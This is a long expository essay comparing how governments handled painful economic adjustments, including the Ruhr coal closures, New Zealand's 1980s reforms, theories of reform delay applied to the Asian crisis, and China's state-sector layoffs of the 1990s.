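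The West German parliament passed a Coal Act in 1968, and late that year more than twenty mining companies began to merge their Ruhr pits into a single firm, Ruhrkohle, later called RAG. A 1951 law had already given workers' representatives half the seats on coal companies' supervisory boards. The merger allowed the industry to shrink without dismissing anyone. When a pit closed, its older miners took early retirement and its younger ones moved to pits where other retirements had left vacancies, or retrained for work elsewhere. Separate companies could not have done this, because the vacancies would have been at a different firm from the closing pit. A man who had worked underground could leave at about 50 and draw a public allowance for up to five years, until his miner's pension began.

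The mines also needed buyers for their coal, and *Coal 2018* (Weberink, 2018) describes the arrangements from the industry association's side. In April 1980 the electricity companies contracted to take fixed and rising amounts of German coal until 1995. A levy on electricity bills, the "coal penny", covered much of the extra cost, which reached the equivalent of €3.2 billion in 1994. That year the Constitutional Court ruled the levy unconstitutional, and coal subsidies had to compete with other spending in the ordinary federal budget.

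This set off the largest protests of the process. In February 1997, after talk of ending the subsidies quickly, the miners' union organised a human chain more than 100 kilometres long through the Ruhr. In March miners stopped work and demonstrated in Bonn, and Helmut Kohl's government agreed a compromise. Aid would fall each year until 2005, nine of the eighteen remaining mines would close, and the workforce would shrink from almost 90,000 to under 40,000, with no compulsory redundancies. More than half the jobs went in about eight years, which is not especially slow.

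Only in 2007 did the federal government, two states, RAG and the union agree to stop mining altogether. *Germany*, a World Resources Institute case study, reports that the miners gave up wage increases and shared shifts to avoid layoffs, while those with at least twenty years' service could retire early. The last mine, Prosper-Haniel in Bottrop, closed on 21 December 2018 (Dobush, 2018, *Germany Closes Its Last Active Coal Mine, Ending 200-year-old Industry*). According to *German Just Transition* (Furnaro, Herpich and colleagues, 2021), no miner went directly from mining into unemployment.

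According to Oei (2020), German hard coal received at least €330 billion in direct and indirect subsidies. Clean Energy Wire cites an environmental group's estimate of up to €337 billion between 1970 and 2016. The second figure is about €1.3 million for each person employed in the industry in 1970, though it includes indirect support that never reached the miners.

The subsidies also delayed the arrival of other employers. Early aid kept uncompetitive jobs going at the expense of new ones for the next generation, according to *Structural change in coal regions as a process of economic and social-ecological transition* (Reitzenstein, Popp and colleagues, 2022). Mining and steel companies refused to sell unused land because a new firm might have hired away their skilled workers. Neither the young people who would need the new jobs nor the households paying the coal penny were represented in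 the negotiations.

### How the two closures compare

| | British coalfields | Ruhr |
|---|---|---|
| Decision lag | Three years, from the abandoned plan of 1981 to that of 1984 | About ten years to the Coal Act of 1968, almost fifty to the decision to end mining |
| Implementation lag | Most jobs gone within ten years | Eleven years from the final decision to the last closure |
| Public cost | No full total; in 2023 about 400,000 people in the coalfields claimed incapacity benefits, for many reasons | €330 billion or more for all German hard coal |
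| Unemployment | 3.7 per cent in 2023, about the national average; 7.3 per cent in 2022 with hidden unemployment, 1.5 points above the average | About 10 per cent in autumn 2020, some four points above the average |
| Unrest | A year-long strike and more than 11,000 arrests | Marches from 1959, and a short strike and mass protests in 1997 |

After sixty years of negotiation and subsidy, the Ruhr had some of the highest unemployment in Germany. The German figures, from *Structural policy supporting the imminent coal exit in Germany*, count registered job-seekers, so they cannot be strictly compared with Britain's. Reitzenstein and colleagues point out, however, that the region lost almost 500,000 coal jobs while its total number of jobs stayed nearly constant. They add that conditions there were unusually good, since the Ruhr is a dense city region and much of the decline took place during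 a long boom.

Britain also saved less than it appears to have. Miners who took redundancy received lump sums that rose with their years of service, and the state then supported many of them for decades. "We're paying to keep people on benefit instead", Fothergill told Channel 4 News. Nobody has produced a comparable total for Britain, but it would have to be enormous to match Germany's.

In Lusatia, a lignite-mining region in the former East Germany, mining jobs fell from 80,000 to 8,000 between 1990 and 1999. Unemployment rose to 20 per cent, and the region lost 18 per cent of its population between 1995 and 2015. This happened under the same federal constitution as the long closure of the Ruhr, but the rest of the East German economy collapsed at the same time, so the case is not a clean test. Still, together with the quiet British closures of the 1960s, it suggests that the pace of job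 losses and the availability of other work nearby matter at least as much as whether the government is majoritarian or consensual. The German bargain clearly protected the miners and kept the peace with them, but the evidence that it helped their children is much weaker.

### New Zealand's reforms

New Zealand's economy had struggled since the 1970s, when oil prices rose and Britain, the main customer for its butter and lamb, joined the European Economic Community. Robert Muldoon's National government responded with subsidies, import controls and, from 1982, a freeze on wages and prices. Labour won the election of 14 July 1984 with 43 per cent of the vote and 56 of the 95 seats. Investors had been selling the currency for weeks, and on 18 July the outgoing government devalued it by 20 per cent on the incoming government's instructions.

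The new finance minister, Roger Douglas, then changed most of the country's economic policy in under three years. The government freed interest rates within weeks, announced an end to most farm subsidies in November 1984 and floated the currency in March 1985. A tax on nearly all goods and services took effect in October 1986, 23 months after Douglas announced it. In 1987 several government departments became companies that had to make a profit. The railways employed more than 20,000 people in the early 1980s and about 5,000 a decade later. Unemployment rose from about 4 per cent in 1986 to about 11 per cent in the early 1990s.

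Few people had to agree to New Zealand's reforms. Parliament had one chamber, and the courts could not strike down its laws. Collective responsibility obliged Labour's twenty cabinet ministers to vote together, so they needed only nine more votes for a majority of the party's 56 members of parliament. In principle, eleven ministers, a majority of the cabinet, could set policy for the country. Douglas later defended moving quickly and on many fronts. He argued that interest groups need time to organise, and that people mind losing a privilege less if everyone else is losing theirs.

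New Zealand voters had little warning of the programme, because hardly any of it was in Labour's 1984 manifesto. Ministers presented the new state companies as an alternative to privatisation, then began to sell them after winning the 1987 election. In 1990 voters, some of them hoping to stop the reforms, replaced Labour with the National party, which had promised to abolish a surtax on the pensions of better-off retired people. National kept the surtax and later raised it. It also extended the reforms, cutting welfare benefits in April 1991 and passing a law the next month that greatly weakened the unions.

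### Why New Zealanders changed the electoral system

In a non-binding referendum in New Zealand on 19 September 1992, 85 per cent of voters rejected the winner-takes-all system. About 70 per cent chose mixed-member proportional representation as the replacement, in which each party's share of the seats roughly matches its share of the vote. Turnout was only 55 per cent. In the binding referendum of 6 November 1993, held with a general election, voters chose the new system over the old one by 54 per cent to 46.

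The speed of the reforms may have weakened the legitimacy of New Zealand's old institutions. The share of New Zealanders with a great deal of confidence in parliament fell from about a third in 1975 to well under a tenth by 1992. Supporters of the Alliance, a new party that opposed the reforms, voted heavily for proportional representation, while most National supporters wanted to keep the old system.

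But people were calling for a new electoral system before the reforms began. In 1981 National won with fewer votes than Labour for the second election running, and the small Social Credit party took 21 per cent of the vote but only two of the 92 seats. Geoffrey Palmer, a law professor who became Labour's justice minister, had complained in 1979 that New Zealand had the fastest lawmakers in the West. He set up a royal commission in early 1985, when the economic programme had barely begun, and it recommended the proportional system in 1986. The change was also partly due to luck. Neither large party wanted it, but the prime minister, David Lange, misread his notes in a televised debate in 1987 and promised a referendum. National then adopted the promise in order to embarrass Labour.

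The slump is another possible cause. Consistent with this, the majority for change shrank as the economy recovered between 1992 and 1993. But the 1993 campaign against change was also much better funded, and turnout was far higher.

Comparisons with similar countries suggest that speed alone does not explain New Zealand's movement against its electoral system. Thatcher's government moved nearly as fast as New Zealand's under the same system, and more than two-thirds of British voters rejected a different one in 2011. But Thatcher had mostly campaigned on the changes she went on to make. Australian Labor governments floated their currency in 1983 and cut tariffs over the following decade, while bargaining with the unions over wages and social benefits. They won five elections in a row, and no comparable movement against the electoral system followed.

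Broken promises are therefore a better explanation than speed, but the two are hard to separate in New Zealand because a cabinet that needs nobody else's agreement can act within days and can just as easily abandon its manifesto. Voters could punish one party for this by electing the other, but after both had done it, they voted to change the electoral system.

### What survived

Most of the New Zealand reforms survive, as their defenders point out. The currency floats, farmers receive little support, and the goods and services tax remains, at a higher rate. Centre-left governments after 1999 kept these policies but replaced the 1991 labour law in 2000, raised the top rate of income tax and eventually bought back the railways. A coalition government had already abolished the pension surtax in 1998. The changes to wage and pension rules, which had many easily identified losers, proved less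 durable than the opening of the economy.

The survival of the remaining reforms is weaker evidence of acceptance than it seems. Under proportional representation, a party has normally needed the support of others to change policy since 1996, so extending or repealing Douglas's programme takes more agreement than introducing it did. By the 2000s, exporters and farmers had also reorganised their businesses around the new rules, and going back would have meant another shock.

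Pit closures last because an abandoned deep mine floods and is very expensive to reopen. The Labour government elected in Britain in 1997 could not have reversed them at a reasonable cost, so the fact that they lasted is almost no evidence of whether mining communities accepted them. The German compromise of 1997 is better evidence, because Gerhard Schröder's coalition of Social Democrats and Greens could have changed the subsidies after it took office in 1998 but kept to the terms. Even that bargain did not hold by consent alone. The 2007 agreement let parliament reconsider in 2012 whether to keep a few mines open, but the European Union would approve further aid only if closure was final, so parliament deleted the clause in 2011.

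## Why governments delay: explanations from the debt and currency crises of the 1980s and 1990s

In August 1982 Mexico announced it could no longer service its foreign debts, and more than a dozen other countries soon followed. They had borrowed heavily in the 1970s, and American interest rates had since risen steeply. Most of their governments knew they had to cut spending, raise taxes or devalue, yet some took a decade to do it. In 1997 a run on the Thai currency spread across much of Asia, and governments there also differed greatly in how fast and how steadily they responded.

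Economists and political scientists looked for reasons why sensible people would delay, as Dutch unions and employers had done for most of the 1970s. Blaming foolish leaders would have meant assuming that the slower countries had more of them. The researchers' explanations differ on whether concentrating power helps.

### Waiting for the other side to pay

In *Why Are Stabilizations Delayed?*, Alesina and Drazen (1991) modelled the delay as a war of attrition, in which each side holds out in the hope that the other will give in first. Two groups, say business and labour, agree that taxes must rise to close the government's deficit but disagree about who should pay. Until they settle this, the government borrows and prints money, and the resulting inflation hurts both groups. Each knows how badly inflation hurts its own members but can only guess how badly it hurts the other side. Whichever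 group gives in first pays the larger share of the new taxes from then on.

A group should hold out as long as the expected gain from waiting a little longer exceeds the cost:

*chance that the rival yields × gain if it does > cost of waiting*

Suppose the government needs 12 billion a year in new taxes from labour and business. The group that gives in will pay 9 billion and the other will pay 3 billion, so winning saves 6 billion a year. At an interest rate of 10 per cent, that saving is worth 60 billion today. Labour loses 1.2 billion for every month the dispute lasts, after counting the taxes it avoids in the meantime. It should wait as long as the chance of business yielding in the next month is above 2 per cent (1.2 divided by 60). Business loses only 0.6 billion a month, so it can wait until the chance of labour yielding falls to 1 per cent.

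At first, each side may think there is a 5 per cent chance that the other will yield within a month. A rival that was suffering badly would have yielded early, so each month without a concession is evidence that the rival can bear more. Labour gives in when its estimate of that chance falls to 2 per cent. The group that inflation hurts more also ends up paying more of the tax, and in many countries that group is the poor.

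In Alesina and Drazen's notation, a group yields when

*h* (2α − 1) / *r* = γ (θ + ½ − α)

Here *h* is the rate at which the rival is likely to yield, α is the loser's share of the new taxes and *r* is the interest rate. The share of spending that the government covers through inflation rather than borrowing is γ, and θ is the harm to the group from each unit of this inflation tax. The left side is the expected gain from waiting and the right side is the net harm, both measured per unit of the taxes needed after the reform. If θ + ½ is smaller than α, waiting does the group no net harm and it never gives in.

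Delay in this model requires both conflict and uncertainty. If a single group knew it had to pay, it would pay at once, since waiting only adds to the bill. If there were two groups and everyone knew which was suffering more, that group would give in immediately because it could not outlast the other.

The loser's share of the cost strongly affects how long reform is delayed. If the groups split the 12 billion evenly, neither gains by waiting and the reform happens at once. If the loser pays 8 billion and the winner 4, the prize falls from 60 billion to 40 billion and labour's threshold rises from 2 to 3 per cent, so labour gives in sooner. Alesina and Drazen treat the share as fixed, as a rough measure of how polarised a country is. A tripartite agreement can change it, since compensation moves some of the cost from the loser to everyone else. This may be the best theoretical reason to expect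 compensation to speed up a decision as well as make it fairer.

Anything that makes a crisis easier to live with delays reform. Brazil tied many wages and prices to past inflation, and this indexation protected people from some of the damage. Dani Rodrik's *Globalization, Social Conflict and Economic Growth* (1997) traces how inflation there rose from 50 per cent a year to 100 per cent in 1979, 200 per cent in 1983 and more than 2,000 per cent in 1990. Several programmes failed before the Real Plan of 1994 worked, and inflation rose after each failure, so indexation delayed reform while the problem grew much worse.

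Alesina and Drazen take much of their evidence from Europe between the wars. In the autumn of 1922 the French finance minister proposed raising income tax by 20 per cent across the board. The Conservatives preferred taxes on goods, the Socialists wanted a levy on capital, and both rejected the plan. Eighteen months of inaction followed, while inflation rose and money left the country. Raymond Poincaré stabilised the franc in 1926, after the right had consolidated its power. His programme was much like one that had failed in 1924, and working people bore most of the burden. In the 1930s France had large deficits again, but waiting hurt less because prices were falling. The parties had still not resolved the dispute when war broke out.

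Israel's experience was similar. The programme that ended its very high inflation in July 1985 included many measures the government had earlier rejected. In the 1989 version of their paper, Alesina and Drazen observe that the programme differed from the failed attempts mainly in placing a heavier burden on labour. A government of national unity carried it out, so the parties shared power even though labour and employers did not share the burden equally.

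Alesina and Drazen expect a stalemate to end when one side becomes dominant. Britain after the First World War fits this well, because the Conservatives were strong enough to close the deficit quickly on terms that suited their own voters. Denmark's successful adjustment from 1982 fits badly, because Poul Schlüter took office that September without an election, at the head of a four-party minority coalition. His government soon suspended the automatic link between wages and prices. Alesina and Drazen mistakenly credit the adjustment to the election of a conservative government with a solid majority.

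### When a shock can break a deadlock

In the war of attrition model, delay is a contest between groups in society. Tsebelis's theory of veto players starts from the formal rules and focuses on whether there is any policy that everyone with a veto would prefer to the present one. In its simplest version, policies are points on a line. Each player has a favourite point and accepts any policy closer to it than the status quo is.

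Suppose the government's budget surplus is 2 percent of national income. One party wants 3 percent, so it accepts anything between 2 and 4. Its coalition partner wants 5 and accepts anything between 2 and 8. They can agree on any surplus between 2 and 4. If a third party that wants a surplus of 1 joins the coalition, it accepts only surpluses between 0 and 2. The only surplus all three accept is then the current one, so it stays at 2.

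More players do not always make agreement harder. If the third party had wanted a surplus of 4, it would have accepted anything between 2 and 6. That range contains everything the first two could already agree on, so the third party would have blocked nothing.

Now suppose a recession turns the surplus of 2 into a deficit of 4, or −4 on the line.

| Party's preferred surplus | Accepts, when the status quo is 2 | Accepts, when the status quo is −4 |
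|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 2 | −4 to 6 |
| 3 | 2 to 4 | −4 to 10 |
| 5 | 2 to 8 | −4 to 14 |
| All three | Nothing | −4 to 6 |

The parties disagree as much as before, but all of them now prefer anything between −4 and 6 to doing nothing. A large shock can therefore end a deadlock without any change to the constitution.

This works only if the shock hurts every party in the same direction. If oil revenue instead lifts the surplus from 2 to 4, the party that wants 5 is closer to its goal and will accept only policies between 4 and 6, while the party that wants 1 will accept only those between −2 and 4. The parties are now on opposite sides of the status quo, so no change can pass. An economic change that enriches some groups and impoverishes others may likewise leave a coalition as stuck as before.

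Even after a shock that hurts everyone, the parties have to choose a point between −4 and 6. One would like a surplus of 1 and another a surplus of 5, and each may hold out for its favourite, which can easily start a war of attrition. The basic veto-player model gives little indication of how long the choice will take. The two theories differ more sharply over what ends a delay. For Tsebelis, the status quo, the players or their preferences have to change. In Alesina and Drazen's model, no outside change is needed, because the accumulated cost of waiting eventually makes one side accept a plan it had rejected.

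### Rodrik on shocks and divided societies

Rodrik was interested less in the date of a reform than in the damage a country suffered. More than fifty developing and developed countries had grown by at least 3 per cent a year per person between 1960 and 1975, and only nine of those kept it up afterwards. Rodrik (1998), in *Where Did All The Growth Go?*, a paper published in its final form in 1999, attributed much of the difference to how societies handled conflict over the losses. He summarised the idea in a formula:

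*change in growth = − external shock × latent social conflict ÷ institutions of conflict management*

Latent social conflict means existing divisions of wealth, ethnicity or region along which people might fight over who bears a loss. The institutions that manage conflict include elections, independent courts, honest officials and social insurance. The formula is a rule of thumb, but it specifies that the three factors multiply. If a shock lowers one country's growth by 1 percentage point, it should lower growth by 2 points in a country with twice the latent conflict, and by 4 points if that country's institutions are also half as strong.

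*Social Conflict and Resilience in the Face of Economic Shocks* (Lai, 2016) summarises a small model that explains why. Two groups share an income of 100, and a shock reduces it to 90. If both accept the loss, each gets 45. If one insists on its old 50 and the other gives way, they get 50 and 40. If both insist on 50, the struggle wastes more output, and they might have only 80 left to share. Where institutions are strong, neither group gains by insisting on its old income, so both accept the loss whatever they think of each other. Where institutions are middling, the outcome depends on how divided the society already is.

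To test the theory, Rodrik built an index by multiplying three measures: the size of the shock, ethnic and linguistic fragmentation, and the inverse of a democracy score. He measured the shock by swings in the prices of a country's exports relative to its imports, weighted by how much they affected national income. Across 92 countries, a rise of one standard deviation in the index went with a fall of 1.2 percentage points in annual growth between 1960–75 and 1975–89. The estimate was 1.4 points when he excluded the richer countries, and 0.7 points when he used income inequality and the quality of government in place of fragmentation and democracy. Once he had accounted for social conflict, a country's openness to trade, government consumption and debt in the early 1970s explained almost nothing more.

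Rodrik (2000), in *Institutions for High-Quality Growth*, then examined democracy separately, comparing growth in 101 countries before and after the year each country's growth trend changed, typically in the late 1970s. After controlling for income, earlier growth, the size of the shock, ethnic divisions and region, he found that moving from the lowest to the highest possible democracy score was associated with a growth slowdown about 3.4 percentage points smaller. Countries fared worse if their executives faced few constraints and better if people outside the elite had access to politics. These results contradicted the common belief that adjusting to a shock takes a strong government insulated from the public.

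Rodrik's own example of a swift response fits this conclusion poorly. South Korea devalued, tightened monetary policy and started saving energy in 1980, and its economy was growing again after one bad year. But the country was under martial law for much of 1980, and in May the army killed many people while crushing an uprising in Gwangju. Turkey also restored some economic balance in 1980 and then came under military rule, which made it much easier to cut the real incomes of workers and farmers. Rodrik thinks the unequal burden of the Turkish adjustment led to repeated cycles in wages and lasting inflation. That supports his view about durability, but neither case suggests that democracies decide faster.

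Rodrik measures growth over many years, which reflects the timing of decisions, their quality, and luck. Later evidence for the theory is also weaker. In a master's essay, Lai retested it on growth collapses between 1964 and 2011 and found that democratic rights still helped to predict how growth changed, but the effects of inequality and ethnic division were not very robust. When Lai compared each country only with itself over time, he found no evidence for the formula's central claim that good institutions soften the effect of social conflict.

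### Thailand and Indonesia in 1997–98

In the Asian crisis, governments had to persuade investors to keep their money in the country. MacIntyre (2001) argues in *Institutions and Investors* that investors want a government that can change a bad policy in time, which is easier when few people have to agree. But they also want it to keep its promises, which is more likely when others can stop it from breaking them. Policy becomes rigid with too many veto players and volatile with too few, so the risk to investors should follow a U-shaped curve, lowest somewhere in the middle.

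MacIntyre compared four neighbouring countries whose economies were broadly similar.

| Country | Spread of veto power | Fall in investment and growth, 1996–98 |
|---|---|---|
| Thailand | Wide | Severe |
| Philippines | Intermediate | Smallest of the four |
| Malaysia | Concentrated | Severe |
| Indonesia | Most concentrated | Extreme |

Thailand's elected governments were weak well before the crash. They were coalitions of about six parties, and *Political Institutions and the Economic Crisis in Thailand and Indonesia* (MacIntyre 1999) traces their weakness to the electoral system. Several members represented each district, so candidates from the same party competed against each other. They won by offering local favours and often by buying votes, which took money and gave them little reason to obey a party leader. A faction that disliked a reform could threaten to leave the coalition and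 bring down the prime minister.

Thailand's central bank began examining the Bangkok Bank of Commerce, a struggling lender, in 1994. It did not take control until May 1996, when the bank had about $3 billion in bad loans and depositors were already rushing to withdraw their money. Several politicians in the prime minister's party had borrowed heavily from the bank. The rescue eventually cost $7 billion. The coalition collapsed that September. Its successor, under Chavalit Yongchaiyudh, was no better able to act against failing finance companies, and politicians had interests in some of them.

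On 2 July 1997 Thailand could no longer defend the baht and let it float. By August the government had suspended 58 finance companies, but it could not decide what to do with them. Chavalit resigned in November. Chuan Leekpai, the leader of the opposition, formed another multi-party coalition, which permanently closed 56 of the 58 in December. The decision lag was about three years, counted from 1994, when officials first took up the problem. Yet the new coalition decided within a month of taking office, under the same division of parliamentary seats that MacIntyre blames for the delay. By then the crash had made the old policy intolerable to nearly everyone, as the veto-player model would predict after a large shock.

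Indonesia had the opposite problem. President Suharto had ruled for three decades, and parliament, the courts and the central bank could not overrule him. Indonesia floated its currency in August 1997, earlier in its crisis than Thailand had, and investors at first approved. In September the government postponed large building projects to save money, but in November Suharto let several go ahead. On 1 November the government closed sixteen banks under an agreement with the International Monetary Fund (IMF), including one partly owned by Suharto's son. Within weeks the son was operating again through another bank.

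The reversals continued in the new year. The January budget assumed an exchange rate that was not credible, and the currency plunged. Suharto signed a second agreement with the IMF nine days later, then considered fixing the exchange rate against its advice and dismissed the governor of the central bank. He made these decisions quickly, but investors could put little trust in them because he could reverse them just as quickly. On 4 May 1998 the government announced steep increases in fuel prices. Students were already protesting, and after soldiers or police shot four of them, riots in Jakarta and other cities killed more than a thousand people. Suharto resigned on 21 May. The currency had lost about 80 per cent of its value, and the economy shrank by nearly 15 per cent.

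Four countries are too few to establish a curve. The Philippines also had a shorter boom before the crash, and Suharto was 76 and in poor health, so investors had reason to worry about the succession whatever his policies were. Although Thailand had many parties, it is an imperfect stand-in for consensus democracy because it lacked the stable party organisations and regular bargaining with unions and employers that let the Dutch or Austrians keep their agreements.

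The Thais concluded that their governments were too weak. In September 1997 parliament approved a new constitution that moved most seats to single-member districts and made it harder for members to switch parties. New Zealand had just changed its electoral system in the other direction, to restrain cabinets that were too strong. In Thailand, Thaksin Shinawatra used the new rules to build a dominant party and won a large majority in 2005. The army overthrew him in 2006 and scrapped the constitution.

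### What the theories predict, and where they conflict

| | Consensus democracy | Majoritarian democracy | Authoritarian state |
|---|---|---|---|
| War of attrition | Slow, unless the groups expect to share the cost fairly evenly | Quick after a clear election result, with the losing side paying more | Quick if opponents cannot block the ruler |
| Veto players | Stuck after small or uneven shocks, able to move after a large one that hurts every player | Quick whenever the governing party wants a change | Quick under one ruler, slower where a party or army must agree |
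| Rodrik's social conflict | Smaller loss of growth | Smaller loss of growth, though less so where the executive is unconstrained | Larger loss, above all in divided societies |
| MacIntyre's curve | Steady with a few partners, rigid with many | Able to act, but at some risk of sudden reversals | Erratic when one person decides alone |

The findings conflict most sharply over constraints on the executive. Rodrik found that countries with more constrained executives came through shocks better. *Who Adjusts and When?* (Alesina, Ardagna and Trebbi, 2006) found in a large sample that governments were more likely to bring down large deficits and high inflation when the executive faced fewer constraints. Such reforms were also more likely in a crisis, early in a government's term, and where one party held a large majority. Both findings can be right because they concern different outcomes. A leader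 who faces few constraints may act sooner and still leave the economy worse off, as Suharto did.

Rodrik and MacIntyre disagree about Thailand, which Rodrik counts as a success for democracy. He argues that Thailand and South Korea handled the crisis better than Indonesia because voters or parliament could replace discredited leaders peacefully, consultation produced agreement on painful measures, and people with complaints did not need to riot. MacIntyre mostly explains why Thailand let the problem grow until July 1997, and Rodrik how it recovered afterwards. Thailand's dispersed power had blocked timely reform, but it also let the country change its government quickly and peacefully.

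South Korea is the better case for Rodrik's argument, because its response was both fast and consultative. Voters elected the opposition leader Kim Dae-jung in December 1997, at the height of the crisis. In January, before taking office, he set up a tripartite commission, which reached an accord on 6 February. Unions accepted layoffs in return for wider unemployment insurance and new rights to organise, and parliament legalised the layoffs about a week later. Acceptance was only partial, since delegates of the more militant union federation voted the accord down and removed the leaders who had signed it. But the process took about a month, compared with more than eight years in the Netherlands.

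Hicken, Satyanath and Sergenti (2005), in *Political Institutions and Economic Performance*, tested several of these ideas on 44 developing countries during the wave of devaluations in 1997–98. They compared each country's growth in the five years after 1997 with its growth in the seven years before. Countries with a middling level of veto power recovered best on one common measure of it, as MacIntyre predicts, but worst on another. A country's score on a standard measure of democracy made no significant difference, which counts against Rodrik. Countries where the leader's party controlled the legislature did recover better.

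Hicken and colleagues found more consistent evidence that the breadth of a leader's accountability mattered, meaning how many people's support the leader needs to stay in power. A ruler who depends on a few generals can keep them loyal with favours even while the economy collapses. One who needs millions of voters cannot do favours for each of them, so has more reason to restore growth. On a scale from 0 to 1, a score just above 0.5 was enough to cancel the average damage from a devaluation. But the scale is crude, giving Singapore the same score as India, and the effect disappeared when they controlled for one of the two veto measures.

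Among rich democracies, the number of parties in government may matter less than any of these theories suggests. Many economists had reported that coalitions run up larger debts than single-party governments because the partners cannot agree on whose spending to cut. *The Political Causes and Effects of Fiscal Adjustments* (Donnelly, 2016) re-examined five of the most cited studies with data on 31 countries from 1961 to 2014. None of the political causes of deficits identified in these studies held up across different samples and methods. A government's cohesion also made no meaningful difference to how far it changed pensions as its population aged.

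## China's state-sector layoffs and the record of other autocracies

China's leaders put off cutting jobs in state-owned firms for about a decade, even though they faced no elections, independent unions or courts that could stop them. The theories of delay predict a quick decision in such cases. Once the leaders gave the order, managers removed tens of millions of people from their posts within a few years.

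### The decision to cut state jobs

Under Mao Zedong the government assigned most city workers to a state or collective employer for life. The employer also provided pensions, health care and other benefits, a package known as the "iron rice bowl". By the 1990s about a third of state workers were surplus, according to most estimates. The government first tried to change the system without hurting existing workers. From 1986 it gave new recruits fixed-term contracts but let existing workers keep their permanent jobs. Gu (2003), in *Labour Market Insecurities in China*, finds that until 1992 labour reform moved much more slowly than the rest of China's economic reforms.

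Hurst's *Xiagang* describes how many workers lost their jobs anyway. The title is the Chinese word for being laid off, literally "stepping down from one's post". By the end of the 1980s, many state firms in several north-eastern cities were effectively bankrupt, and perhaps millions of people there had lost their work and pay. Officials avoided the word "unemployed", which was too embarrassing in a workers' state. In the early 1990s the same problems spread to inland provinces such as Hubei and Sichuan.

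The government ran trials of open layoffs from 1994, and in 1996 and 1997 its industrial ministries set targets for job cuts, including two million in engineering and 1.2 million in textiles. In September 1997 Jiang Zemin, the party leader, endorsed "cutting workers to increase efficiency" at the Communist Party's Fifteenth Congress. In December Zhu Rongji, who became premier the following March, repeated the order more bluntly. Hurst puts the number of laid-off workers at at least 30 million by the end of 1998.

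Many of those people had lost their jobs years earlier, and the government was only now admitting it. The new layoffs were concentrated in mining regions and in fairly healthy coastal cities such as Shanghai and Nanjing. Firms there received quotas for the share of staff they had to cut, and to meet them, some dismissed workers they needed. Quotas are quick to issue, but these did not account for whether a particular factory was overstaffed.

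China's decision lag was about eleven years, counting from 1986, when it introduced labour contracts and passed a bankruptcy law. The Dutch took eight years to reach their wage bargain. No Chinese institution had a formal veto, but the leaders feared what sacked workers might do, particularly after workers joined the student protests of 1989. The leaders also had little to offer those they sacked, because pensions and health care still came from the employer.

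### Why nobody knows how many people lost their jobs

Official figures from the period contradict one another, sometimes on the same day. Solinger (2001), in *Why We Cannot Count the Unemployed*, collected dozens, including these:

| Source | Period covered | Workers laid off |
|---|---|---|
| Xinhua, the state news agency, December 1997 | To date | 25 million |
| State Statistical Bureau, reported in February 1998 | To date | 12 million |
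| Labour minister, March 2000 | 1999 | 11.74 million |
| Xinhua, the same day in March 2000 | 1999 | 6.5 million |

Later researchers have not settled how many workers were dismissed. Xia (2025), in *The SOE Reform, Massive Layoff and Private Economy Boom in China*, gives a figure of more than 28 million, and *Human capital and the re‐employment of retrenchment labor in urban China* gives more than 37 million by the end of the 1990s.

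Some of the disagreement comes from announcements that mixed up yearly and running totals, or did not make clear whether they included people who had since found work. A better calculation could fix those problems, but Solinger argues that the true number is unknowable because the government never collected it. Workers counted as laid off only if they had held a permanent state job from before 1986 (or an unexpired contract), had lost it because the firm was in difficulty but kept a formal tie to the firm, and had found no other work. They generally counted as unemployed only if their employer had formally gone bankrupt, and officials often refused to let the most desperate firms do so because those firms could not pay what they would then owe their staff.

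Everyone else fell into another category, such as "long holiday" or early retirement. In one sample of 2,827 "retirees", more than a fifth had retired between the ages of 29 and 38. A firm that registered its laid-off workers had to pay part of their allowance, so firms without money did not register them. Some local governments exaggerated the number of laid-off workers to get more subsidy. A Wuhan taxi driver told Solinger that he wanted his old factory to lay him off, but it refused because it would then owe him the allowance.

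Gu estimates that adding the recorded laid-off workers to the registered unemployed raises the official urban unemployment rate for 1997 from 2.7 to 8.9 per cent, and even that omits the people whom nobody registered. Official figures could similarly undercount jobs lost to AI if they depend on employers' reports and narrow definitions.

### Allowances and new work

The government did plan to compensate workers. It tried out a Re-employment Project in 30 cities in 1994 and extended it to the whole country the next year. Shanghai then developed the re-employment service centre, which other cities copied. Each centre was supposed to support laid-off workers for up to three years by paying them a living allowance, covering their insurance contributions, offering retraining and finding them new jobs. The firm, the local government and the unemployment insurance fund were to provide the money.

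Solinger found in *Labour Market Reform and the Plight of the Laid-off Proletariat* (2002) that most of this help did not arrive. Officially, 95 per cent of laid-off workers had entered a centre by the end of 1999, and most of those were receiving their allowance. But the official trade union in Hubei province surveyed nearly 2,500 workers and found that only 36 per cent were getting it. In Wuhan, the provincial capital, a union official said that only 76,000 of 400,000 surplus or laid-off workers had a place in a centre. Many local governments could not afford their share, so they limited the number of places. The firms in the worst difficulty had the most people to support and were the least able to pay.

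The allowances that did arrive were small. The Chinese economist Hu Angang put the average allowance in 1997 at 15 per cent of the average wage, whereas Dutch disability insurance had once paid 80 per cent of lost earnings. In 2000 the Chinese government announced that it would set up no more centres, and from 2001 newly dismissed workers went straight onto the labour market.

Most of the laid-off workers were middle-aged, and many had missed secondary school during the Cultural Revolution, the political upheaval that began in 1966. *The New Crowd of the Dispossessed* (Solinger 2001) cites a 1997 survey of 1,300 laid-off workers in 55 cities, in which 58 per cent were living on less than 200 yuan a month. In 1999 the average urban state worker earned 695 yuan a month, while only about one in eight laid-off workers had more than 500. In a union study, 60 per cent of those with new work were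 running stalls and fewer than 7 per cent had a formal contract. In another survey, covering ten cities, 68 per cent of re-employed people had been in their new jobs for six months or less. Giles (2008) also reports long spells of unemployment and many early exits from the labour force.

Other people gained from the reform. Xia credits the layoffs with helping to start China's private-sector boom. In *Reluctant Entrepreneurs*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) found that the layoffs increased the number of new businesses, and that firms founded by people pushed into business by the layoffs did better than those founded at other times. Both findings are compatible with Solinger's, since a few successful founders can create a lot of output while most of their former colleagues work as street vendors.

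### Protest, prison and relief

Workers protested throughout these years, usually against their own factory and over unpaid wages, pensions or severance. The largest protests came in March 2002. In Liaoyang, a north-eastern industrial city, thousands of workers from several factories marched together and accused managers and officials of theft. In Daqing, tens of thousands of former oil workers demonstrated over their severance terms. Police arrested the Liaoyang organisers, and a court later sentenced two of them, Yao Fuxin and Xiao Yunliang, to seven and four years in prison for subversion. The authorities also paid part of the money owed and prosecuted the former manager of one of the factories.

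Local officials often punished the organisers of protests and paid the other protesters. This kept protests from spreading between workplaces, but it also showed other workers that protesting could get them paid. Police across the country counted about 8,700 "mass incidents" in 1993 and 58,000 in 2003, although these included disputes over land, taxes and many other issues.

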